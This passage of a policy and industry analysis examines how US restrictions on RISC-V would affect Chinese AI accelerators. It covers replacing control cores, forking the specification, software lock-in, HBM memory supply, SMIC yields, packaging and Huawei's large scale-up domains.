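- Ban on American standards work: keep using the ratified specification. A fork would become attractive only if new extensions stalled or Chinese members lost their say in them.
- Licence rule on US core designs: stay with RISC-V, but use a core from a Chinese or Taiwanese supplier, an open-source core or an in-house one.
- Limits on toolchain support: keep the public compilers and hire more people to maintain them.
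- Foundry rule against RISC-V chips: replace the control core, at least in chips that a complying foundry makes. Only this rule gives designers a strong reason to leave RISC-V.

### Keeping the ratified specification

*RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the base instruction sets as frozen, meaning their specifications will not change. A program compiled today should therefore still run on a RISC-V core designed ten years from now. The company keeps its decoder (the circuit that identifies each instruction), its compiler, its debugging tools and its kernels (short programs that run on an accelerator, such as one that multiplies two matrices).

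A company that licensed its control core from an American supplier might need a different RISC-V core, but small ones are not very hard to design. Luke Wren, an engineer at Raspberry Pi, designed one called Hazard3 in his spare time, and it now ships in Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller. In *RISC-V on Raspberry Pi Pico 2*, Wren says he took less than a week to turn one of his earlier cores into a version that could run a standard benchmark. He then worked on it on and off for about two years before the first RP2350 design went to the foundry.

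AI agents can now do much of this work faster. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished layout for a RISC-V core in 12 hours. The core reaches 1.48 GHz in simulation, on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. It supports the 32-bit base instruction set plus multiplication, so it resembles Tenstorrent's control cores, which run at 1 GHz. Without caches, it covers about 2,800 square micrometres. At that size, the 320 control cores in a group of 64 Tensix cores would take up 0.9 square millimetres, compared with 400 square millimetres for the whole P920.

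In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), LLM agents extended and tested a simple RISC-V core, while people set the goals and approved the results. The recorded work includes 115 simulations, 40 versions for a reprogrammable chip and four runs on a physical board.

Most of the cost of a commercial core goes on verification, checking that it executes every instruction correctly. Semiconductor Engineering's *RISC-V Verification Challenges Spread* reports the traditional assumption that verification takes 60% to 80% or more of a project's cost and time. Mistakes are expensive because sending a design to a foundry can cost tens of millions of dollars each time, as Krishna and colleagues point out.

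RISC-V designers can share part of this work. Semiconductor Engineering's *An Insider's View Of Verifying Custom RISC-V Processor Cores* describes a team that ran thousands to tens of thousands of tests every night and checked its cores against a reference model, a program that behaves exactly as the specification requires. The Design Conductor agent used Spike, a public RISC-V simulator, as its reference model. A company that switches to another RISC-V core must repeat the tests but does not need to write a new reference model.

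### Developing a Chinese fork

A fork would start as a copy of the ratified specification, so existing programs, compilers and cores would all work with it at first. The two versions would drift apart only as each gained new extensions, such as different matrix instructions. For each new extension, Chinese companies would have to:

- write the specification and add it to the reference model and the tests
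- extend their decoders and verify the result
- add the instructions to their copy of LLVM or GCC, and merge those changes into each new public version
- write kernels that use the instructions and debugging tools that recognise them.

They could keep everything they had built for the ratified part, along with their matrix engines, memory systems and links.

A fork with too many optional features would be expensive to verify. Semiconductor Engineering suggests assuming that each optional feature of a core could double the verification work. Chinese companies could limit this work by agreeing on one short list of extensions, but they would give up some of the freedom that makes RISC-V attractive.

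There seems to be no published estimate of what a national fork would cost. Huawei's add-ons to two large public projects give some idea of the recurring work. One add-on, torch_npu, connects PyTorch to Huawei's chips but sits outside the main PyTorch code. In *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, McMahon reports a Huawei engineer's explanation that such add-ons often become unstable because changes to PyTorch are not automatically tested against them.

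The other add-on adapts vLLM, a popular program for running language models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) found that each new version required another round of patching, tuning and checking. A Chinese copy of LLVM would probably require similar work, but less if the public LLVM project accepted the Chinese processor instructions.

### Replacing the control core

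Nvidia has already replaced the instruction set of a controller in its GPUs, moving from a proprietary one to RISC-V while it continued to sell GPUs. Nvidia shipped about 3 billion of the earlier controller, called Falcon, over ten years. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), Nvidia began the change in 2016 because it needed a 64-bit core, and its chips now typically contain 10 to 40 RISC-V cores each. The Turing generation, released in 2018, was the first with a RISC-V system processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*.

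Nvidia added a private RISC-V extension for 2-kilobyte memory pages, which made old software run 50% faster. Most of Nvidia's RISC-V cores do management work, so the switch to RISC-V was probably easier than replacing cores that issue commands to a matrix engine.

The rest of a chip may depend very little on its processor's instruction set. The RP2350, for example, has two Arm cores and two RISC-V Hazard3 cores, and the user chooses between them when the chip starts. RISC-V International notes that the Hazard3 cores can use all the same timers, controllers and connections as the Arm cores. An accelerator is far more complicated. Tenstorrent's would be fairly easy to convert to another instruction set, but the P920 would need more changes because its matrix instructions are part of its RISC-V program.

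| Part | Ratified RISC-V | Chinese fork | Arm-compatible control core | Private control core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Keep | Extend | Comes with the new core | Design |
| Verification | Repeat only if the core changes | Extend the tests and reference model | Check the new core's connections to the chip | Write a reference model and tests, then verify everything |
| Compiler back end, which produces the instructions | Keep | Extend and maintain | Use public compilers | Write |
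| Kernels | Keep | Keep, and add some for new instructions | Recompile, and rewrite any assembly code | Recompile, and rewrite any assembly code |
| Debugging tools | Keep | Extend | Adapt existing tools | Write |
| Matrix engine, memory system, links | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

An Arm-compatible core requires a licence from Arm. Wren started with an Arm-compatible design and abandoned it when he realised he could never share it. Chinese companies can probably still license small Arm cores, because Arm needs export licences only for certain high-performance processors. Companies on the Entity List may find this harder.

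A private core avoids the licence but needs new tools. The easiest version to build might be a RISC-V core with its instruction bits rearranged. The designer could keep most of the circuit, change the decoder, and edit the compiler's tables of instruction bit patterns. Whether such a core still counted as RISC-V would depend on how BIS worded the rule.

No public estimate exists of what it costs to switch an accelerator's control core. Krishna and colleagues estimate that developing a whole leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. The control core is a small part of that, and a company that waited until its next chip to switch would not have to pay for an extra production run. Cambricon spent 357 million yuan in 2025 on its whole system software, so a back end for one small core should cost far less.

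### The performance cost of a slower control core

Suppose that control takes a share t of the running time and that the new core needs k times as long for the same work. If a program used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes (1 − t) + tk. Throughput falls to

1 ÷ (1 − t + tk).

With t = 5% and k = 1.5, the program takes 1.025 units and throughput falls by about 2.4%. The table gives the loss for other values:

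| Share of time spent on control (t) | k = 1.5 | k = 1.75 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 8% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 13.8% |
| 15% | 7.0% | 10.1% | 23.1% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 31.0% | 54.5% |

These figures are illustrative, because there seems to be no public measurement of t for a complete workload on a Chinese accelerator.

The RP2350 provides a rough guide to k. Tom's Hardware's *What's inside the Raspberry Pi Pico 2's RP2350?* places Hazard3's speed between those of two small Arm cores, the Cortex-M0+ and the Cortex-M33. The Chip Letter lists the Arm cores' benchmark scores as 2.33 and 4.09, a ratio of about 1.75. Even replacing the faster Arm core with the slower one would therefore give a k of only about 1.75. A value of 3 seems pessimistic, especially since control cores are so small that a designer could add a second one.

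For t, the best evidence comes from Huawei's chips, where a scalar unit does the control work. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. It gives the scalar unit's activity for four of the most time-consuming vector kernels:

| Kernel | Share of computing time | Time the scalar unit was busy |
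|---|---|---|
| Converting number formats | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Addition | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| Training loss for the part that selects which tokens to read | 5.5% | 96.0% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding the results gives about 8% of all computing time, most of it from the last kernel. The true t could be lower, because the scalar unit often works at the same time as the other units, or higher, because the sum leaves out scalar work in the other kernels.

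The values can be much larger when an engine gets small jobs. *The Configuration Wall* (Van Delm, Crols and colleagues, 2025) analyses Gemmini, an open-source matrix engine controlled by a RISC-V core. The engine needs 1,024 cycles at full speed to multiply two 64-by-64 matrices. Before it can start, the core has to send it 160 custom instructions, each of which takes two ordinary instructions to prepare. At three cycles per instruction, this takes 160 × 3 × 3 = 1,440 cycles, so the engine works only about 41% of the time. Including the instructions that pack several settings into one number lowers that share to 27%. Larger matrices would need far fewer commands for each multiplication.

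Gemmini can't accept new settings while it is working, and the formula for throughput also assumes that setup and computation don't overlap. Many accelerators, however, can prepare the next job during the current one. Suppose the engine takes 100 cycles for each job and the control core takes 40 to prepare the next. If the core took 1.5 times as long, it would finish in 60 cycles and the engine wouldn't have to wait. If it took three times as long, preparation would take 120 cycles, so each job would take 20% longer.

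Better compilers can more than make up for the speed lost to a slower core. Van Delm and colleagues wrote a compiler that skips settings that have not changed and prepares the next job early. It doubled the average speed of OpenGeMM, another engine with a RISC-V control core, on the same hardware.

Data movement would still limit the speed of many kernels even if control added no delay. *CANN Bench* (2026) calculates the shortest possible running time for 1,060 test cases on Huawei's chips, assuming that every unit runs at full speed and that all the work overlaps. The calculation leaves out the scalar unit, so it assumes that control takes no time. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of cases, vector arithmetic in 26% and matrix arithmetic in 11%.

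### Software lock-in above the instruction set

Most AI developers write Python programs in PyTorch or a similar framework. PyTorch passes each operation to a lower layer of software, which is CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's. That layer chooses a kernel that a compiler has already turned into the chip's instructions. Specialists sometimes write their own kernels, usually in a language like C. If a chip maker changed its control core and recompiled its kernels, its customers could keep their PyTorch programs.

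Switching from CUDA to CANN is much harder. McMahon explains that developers who leave CUDA usually have to rewrite large parts of their code. They also lose Nvidia's finely tuned libraries and the help of a large community. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help them move their training code.

Huawei controls its whole stack, from the CANN software to the instruction set of its DaVinci cores, and still has trouble with software. The research group Epoch AI dates CANN's first release to 2018 and considers it still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

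Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN. The account comes from the Financial Times, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. DeepSeek may also have started working with CANN only that spring, which would have left little time to adapt its programs. None of these causes is a shortcoming of the instruction set, although slow connections are a hardware problem that better software can only partly offset.

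Huawei's software has improved a lot since then. In April 2026, Huawei and Cambricon both supported DeepSeek's V4 models on the day of release, which only Nvidia could do before, according to TrendForce (2026). Huawei says its chips did part of the training for the smaller model, V4-Flash (The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports, from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, that DeepSeek spent months reworking its software for Huawei's Ascend chips.

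The Shenzhen team's results show how much performance such work can add. The team started with a public recipe for training V4-Pro that used 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. They raised this to 34.22%, or 2.93 times as much, by dividing the model differently among chips, overlapping communication with computing and rewriting kernels. A 2.4% loss from a slower control core is small by comparison. Tom's Hardware cautions that the team only post-trained the model, which is much less demanding than training it from scratch.

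Users outside these partnerships still have a hard time. Yu ran two V4-Flash models on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. He had to make twelve changes to the vLLM add-on and turn off several speed optimizations. One service handled about four streams of requests well, but its total output fell with six. It also crashed so often that it needed a separate program to check it every 30 seconds and restart it. Yu concludes that engineering work, not hardware, accounts for most of the cost of using such a system. He tested only one server and one series of software versions, so later releases may have fixed some of these faults.

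*Programming RISC-V accelerators via Fortran* (Brown, Davies and LeClair, 2025) points out that RISC-V accelerators, such as Tenstorrent's, also tend to have their own programming models, so developers have to rewrite their code for each one. The paper presents a compiler that translates ordinary Fortran programs for Tenstorrent's chips using MLIR, a shared set of parts for building compilers. MLIR also works for chips that don't use RISC-V.

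### The benefits of shared RISC-V tools

Small Chinese companies have more to lose from a restriction than Huawei, because they can't afford to write everything themselves. Cambricon's yearly spending on system software equals more than a third of Enflame's revenue. If several small companies used the same matrix instructions, they could share a compiler, a reference model, debugging tools and many kernels.

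A ratified matrix extension would also help compilers produce faster code. Programmers usually have to insert custom instructions by hand, in a form that the compiler may not remove or reorder. Van Delm and colleagues explain that this prevents the compiler from skipping repeated settings or preparing the next job early. With standard instructions, engineers could add these optimizations to a public compiler once for everyone. But the compiler built by Van Delm and colleagues shares most of its optimizations between engines with different instructions, and needs only a short translation step for each engine. Common compiler software can therefore provide part of the benefit without a common instruction set.

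Nvidia gains from sharing RISC-V work inside and outside the company. It uses one software stack for more than 30 control and management jobs on its RISC-V cores. It also proposed one of its private extensions, pointer masking, as a standard, and other RISC-V members now use it. A ban on American standards work would stop contributions like this, and a fork would make it harder for Chinese designers to use contributions from engineers in other countries.

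Chinese companies would lose only some of these benefits by forking RISC-V, since they could still share tools with each other. Huawei, Biren, Enflame and Moore Threads have already joined an alliance to make AI models portable between Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware, common model formats and programming interfaces are more realistic than common low-level software, because the members' chips are so different. A group of companies that used the same RISC-V extensions could share more low-level software, but the largest chipmakers would have little reason to join.

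AI agents may reduce the effort spent on duplicated work. The Shenzhen team used one to speed up its most complicated kernels. But *SLAI T-Rex* notes that this is harder on non-Nvidia chips, because their hardware and programming languages are less common, whereas AI models have learned from plenty of public CUDA code. Even less public code would exist for a small company's private instruction set.

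## Memory, fabrication and interconnect as limits on Chinese output

A Chinese accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, logic dies from a foundry and fast links to other accelerators, whatever instruction set its control cores run. Memory is the scarcest of these in 2026, at least for Huawei, and it seems to be what currently limits total output, so more of the other inputs would not raise it. Fabrication mainly limits how fast each chip can be. Huawei is strongest in the links between chips, which partly make up for the slow chips.

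The most detailed public numbers come from Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production. Huawei is by far the largest part of the Chinese industry, and its rivals depend on much the same memory makers and foundry. The model's medians are rough because several inputs are analysts' guesses, but even large errors would not close the gap with Nvidia.

### From memory wafers to accelerators

HBM starts out as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A factory makes DRAM dies on silicon wafers, tests them and stacks eight or twelve good ones on top of each other. A packaging company then mounts the stacks beside the logic dies. Epoch AI follows the same route to estimate how many Ascend accelerators China's own HBM could support:

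1. Wafers: CXMT, China's largest memory maker, started about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028.
2. Timing: the factory reaches these rates only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Allowing for both cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter.
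3. Huawei's share: Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth of CXMT's output, all of it for Huawei.
4. Yield: some memory dies fail, and so do some stacks and some finished packages.
5. Stacks per chip: the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current chip that uses HBM, takes four stacks. In the 96-gigabyte model each holds 24 gigabytes.
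6. Computing power: dividing the chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second gives its value in H100-equivalents.

The result for 2026 is about 240,000 accelerators, which need 960,000 stacks. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Huawei's 75%, plus XMC's contribution, comes to about 76,500 wafers. By this rough calculation, each wafer supplies only about 12.5 stacks that end up in a working product, or 100 good memory dies.

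Huawei will make far more than 240,000 accelerators in 2026, because it has other memory to use. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, before the US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The Ascend 910B needs four such stacks and the 910C needs eight, but a fifth of the packages fail, so each working chip uses up five or ten. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs:

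300,000 × 5 + 610,000 × 10 = 7.6 million stacks.

That left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

The table shows Epoch AI's medians for 2026. The last column applies its conversion method to each row.

| Accelerator | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
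| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made by CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The older 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100 and the newer 950 for only about 0.5, partly because the 910C has larger logic dies. The 910C also has no 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit speed.

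Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The accelerators with Chinese HBM provide about 14% of Huawei's computing power, which is equal to 0.5% of Nvidia's. Huawei is probably further behind in practice because its CANN software is less mature.

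### CXMT's yields

CXMT plans to begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, by the end of 2026, although only 20% to 30% of its output is usable. These figures come from people who spoke to Reuters, as relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). About 70% of the output of SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is usable. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

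SemiAnalysis had arrived at a similar yield for the older HBM3. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that 35% of the memory dies pass their tests and 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for a combined yield of about 25%. They consider stacking the harder problem to solve. Heat and pressure crack or warp the thin dies, bonds between layers fail, and a stack of twelve can fail in more places than a stack of eight.

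Better yields could help Huawei as much as new factories. If CXMT and XMC raised their yields from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same number of wafers would supply 2.8 times as many memory stacks, enough for about 670,000 accelerators instead of 240,000.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. CXMT's listing prospectus does not mention HBM among the uses for the 29.5 billion yuan it planned to raise. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow quickly in 2027 and 2028, because they think the government will press for it.

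The 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may not exist by the end of the year. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Epoch AI's estimate has some support from SemiAnalysis, which forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. But that was a forecast, and Downing was writing when the year was almost over.

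### The dispute over the Ascend 950PR's memory

Half of the accelerators in the table are 950PRs, and it is unclear what kind of memory they use. Huawei describes it as HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops.

Epoch AI has three main reasons for thinking the 950PR uses LPDDR rather than HBM. The chip reads 1.6 terabytes per second from its memory, half as much as the 910C, although both have 128 gigabytes. A picture that purports to show the 950PR has large memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs thousands of very short wires. When mass production began in early 2026, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM. Epoch AI also says the memory could be a custom design between the two, in which case the disagreement would be partly about what to call it.

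Some evidence supports Huawei. The draft programme of ISSCC 2027, a leading chip conference, includes a paper on Huawei-designed HBM, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Wang and colleagues also expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, which could reduce their bandwidth disadvantage. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), a short Chinese market report, describes a stack of five bonded layers with a 4,096-bit connection and says that the next Ascend, the 960, will reach 9.6 terabytes per second. These figures need confirmation because the report summarises investment research and is optimistic in tone.

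Even if Huawei designed the memory, a factory has to make the DRAM inside it, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named one. Whether the memory is real HBM doesn't change the 2026 total, because Epoch AI counts the 750,000 chips either way. It matters more for later years, because if Huawei can already get hundreds of thousands of chips' worth of real HBM from Chinese factories, the memory shortage is less severe than Epoch AI believes.

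The 950PR is useful even with slow memory. Memory speed matters most when a language model generates an answer. When the model processes a prompt, it handles many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei built the 950PR for processing prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

### Smuggled memory and rising prices

Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, may depend on foreign memory again. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei told some customers the chip would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to obtain it themselves. Neither company is allowed to sell that memory to China. Both told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

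In one smuggling route the report describes, a chip design company orders processors too weak for any data centre, and packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to them. The packages go to Hong Kong, since US rules classify them by processor, not memory. Couriers carry them in suitcases and cars to mainland China, where workshops loosen the solder with heat, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp on the way.

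Nobody knows how much memory arrives like this. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 accelerators is also speculative. Epoch AI estimated it from the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors accused of smuggling, assuming that memory sold for $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of it went to Huawei.

That price now looks low. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000 in late 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the later price is about $167 per gigabyte. The distributors' prices may be much lower than the broker's, but if they rose in a similar way, the revenue represents less memory than Epoch AI assumed.

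Accelerator prices have also risen. Huawei raised the quoted price of its 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar raised their prices by similar amounts. At the broker's price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of Huawei's price for the card.

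Higher prices also make Huawei's chips less competitive with Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, at which Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 provides more than six times as much.

### Transistor density and die size at SMIC

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with N+3, its newest mass-production process. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Nvidia can therefore put roughly twice as many arithmetic units into the same area.

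SMIC is behind because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It uses older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which is slower and more prone to error. Its next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but yields make this expensive. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one. With D defects per square millimetre, the share of dies of area A that have no defect is

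e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and supposes that 70% of them work. That implies about one defect for every 384 square millimetres. The table applies the same rate to larger dies, on a wafer 300 millimetres across and without allowing for waste at the edge:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% | 361 |
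| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Close to the largest die a foundry can print | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The Ascend 950 and 910C each have two logic dies, but the 950's are smaller, so a wafer could supply about 31 Ascend 950s but only 9 Ascend 910Cs. Although the 950 is slower, Huawei would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it. TSMC, which has better yields than SMIC, made many of the 910C's dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei moved to smaller dies because it now has to rely on SMIC.

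True yields are probably higher than those in the table, because a designer can switch off a defective part of a die and sell the rest. Huawei does offer versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 matrix engines.

### Whether logic wafers are short too

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Huawei would run out of memory well before it ran out of SMIC's wafers. It estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei also had more than 2.9 million logic dies that it had obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls. The report calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

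The yield table allows a check on the first half of this argument. In the model, Huawei makes 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail, each wafer supplies 25 working accelerators, so Huawei needs about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If only half of the phone chips worked instead of 70%, Huawei would need about 9,500 wafers a month, or 16%. SMIC also has to make phone chips and Cambricon's accelerators with the same capacity, but there seems to be room for all of them.

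But Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic about how many Ascends Huawei could make. They wrote that it would not make even 1 million in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Ten days after their article appeared, Huawei presented the 950PR, which it had designed around slower memory, and it planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. Engineers can therefore partly work around a binding constraint by changing the product, although this reduces performance.

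There is less evidence that wafers are also short. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand, but Huawei did not identify the missing input. Cambricon's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, but that shortage could also have been in either memory or logic. Epoch AI assumes that memory will be the main limit on production through 2028 but accepts that logic or packaging might limit it first, in which case its figures for domestic production are upper limits.

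Two other observations suggest that memory limits output. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the United States for looser controls on HBM in their 2025 trade negotiations, but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC. The chipmakers' price increases in 2026 also followed the price of memory. Wafers could still become scarce later. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by mid-2026, and every new Ascend generation needs more silicon.

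### Packaging and the speed of each chip

Packaging companies mount the logic dies and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon whose fine wires connect them. If one connection fails, the whole package may be lost, including working HBM. Larger packages hold more expensive parts and have more connections that can fail.

Huawei will need larger packages to meet its own targets. Its roadmap doubles performance from the Ascend 950 to the 960 and again to the 970 in 2028, a fourfold gain. The move to N+4 provides about 1.2x, so most of the remaining 3.3x has to come from larger dies or more dies per package.

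China is fairly strong in chip packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work there for decades, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have learned from it. Many of the tools for bonding dies are also free of export controls. Huawei plans to use them to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Large dies will be difficult to stack. At the defect rate in the example, a stack of two phone chips would work about half the time, while a stack of two 800-square-millimetre dies would work only 1% to 2% of the time, even if the bonding never failed.

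Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, almost seven times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI expected the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027, when the 950 would still be competing with Nvidia's Rubin, which does 35 quadrillion.

In September 2026, Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved the first, the 960DT, three quarters earlier, to the start of 2027. Huawei's figures for its next large system imply about 3.9 quadrillion operations per second for each 960. If the chip arrives on time, Rubin's lead in 2027 will be about nine times instead of 17.5 times. But an earlier launch does not supply more memory, and Huawei has reportedly asked customers to find their own memory for the 960DT.

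### Huawei's large scale-up domains

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. It has said it aims to meet long-term demand with large systems built on the manufacturing processes available to China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in connecting chips.

Nvidia's standard scale-up domain is a rack of 72 GPUs. The network inside the rack is non-blocking, meaning that all 72 GPUs can send data to each other at the full 900 gigabytes per second at the same time. Data that leaves the rack travels over a separate network at about 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, about a ninth of the speed, so Nvidia's software keeps the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

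Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks. Its network is also non-blocking, and each chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second. That is less than half as much as one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack. Together they can send about 154 terabytes per second, compared with 65 for Nvidia's rack.

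The systems for the 950 and 960 are larger. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei promised domains of 8,192 and 15,488 chips, and many comparisons still use those numbers. In September 2026 it announced smaller domains, according to Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). The maximum rises from 1,024 chips to 4,096 with the 960.

| System | Chips in the domain | Link per chip, one way (terabytes per second) | Status |
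|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 0.4 | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 1,024 | 1.0 | In commercial use |
| Huawei Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | About 1.1 on the 2025 roadmap | Launched September 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Due in the second half of 2026 |

The figure of 1,024 fits the design Epoch AI describes for the 950. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a block of 1,024 chips, and a further layer of switches joins eight blocks into a system of 8,192. Huawei may have delivered the block without that further layer of switches.

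In these large networks, neighbouring chips have a short, direct connection, but data for a distant chip passes through several links that other chips also use, which can slow it down. Huawei's 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, whereas Nvidia's figure is the rate at which any GPU in the rack can reach any other. Huawei has not published the measurements needed for a fair comparison, such as how much data can pass between the two halves of a full system.

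How much this matters depends on the program. Many large language models consist of hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts are spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The messages between chips are tiny (Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes), so how quickly a chip can start a message matters more than the bandwidth of its links. A large Huawei domain should run these models well, but it is less suited to training jobs in which every chip exchanges a lot of data with every other chip.

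Large domains also need a great deal of optical equipment, which uses power and breaks down. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei (2026) placed the units that convert electrical signals to optical ones within a few centimetres of the chips. It says that 5,500 of these units replace 48,000 separate modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and double the time between faults. The power saving is about 134 watts per chip. So far Huawei is the only source for these figures.

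Huawei can replace fast chips with a larger number of slow ones only if it has enough memory for them all, and adding chips makes the memory shortage worse. On paper, it takes 486 Ascend 950s to match the 4-bit throughput of 72 B300s. With four stacks each, the 950DTs would need 1,944 stacks of HBM, while the B300s need 576.

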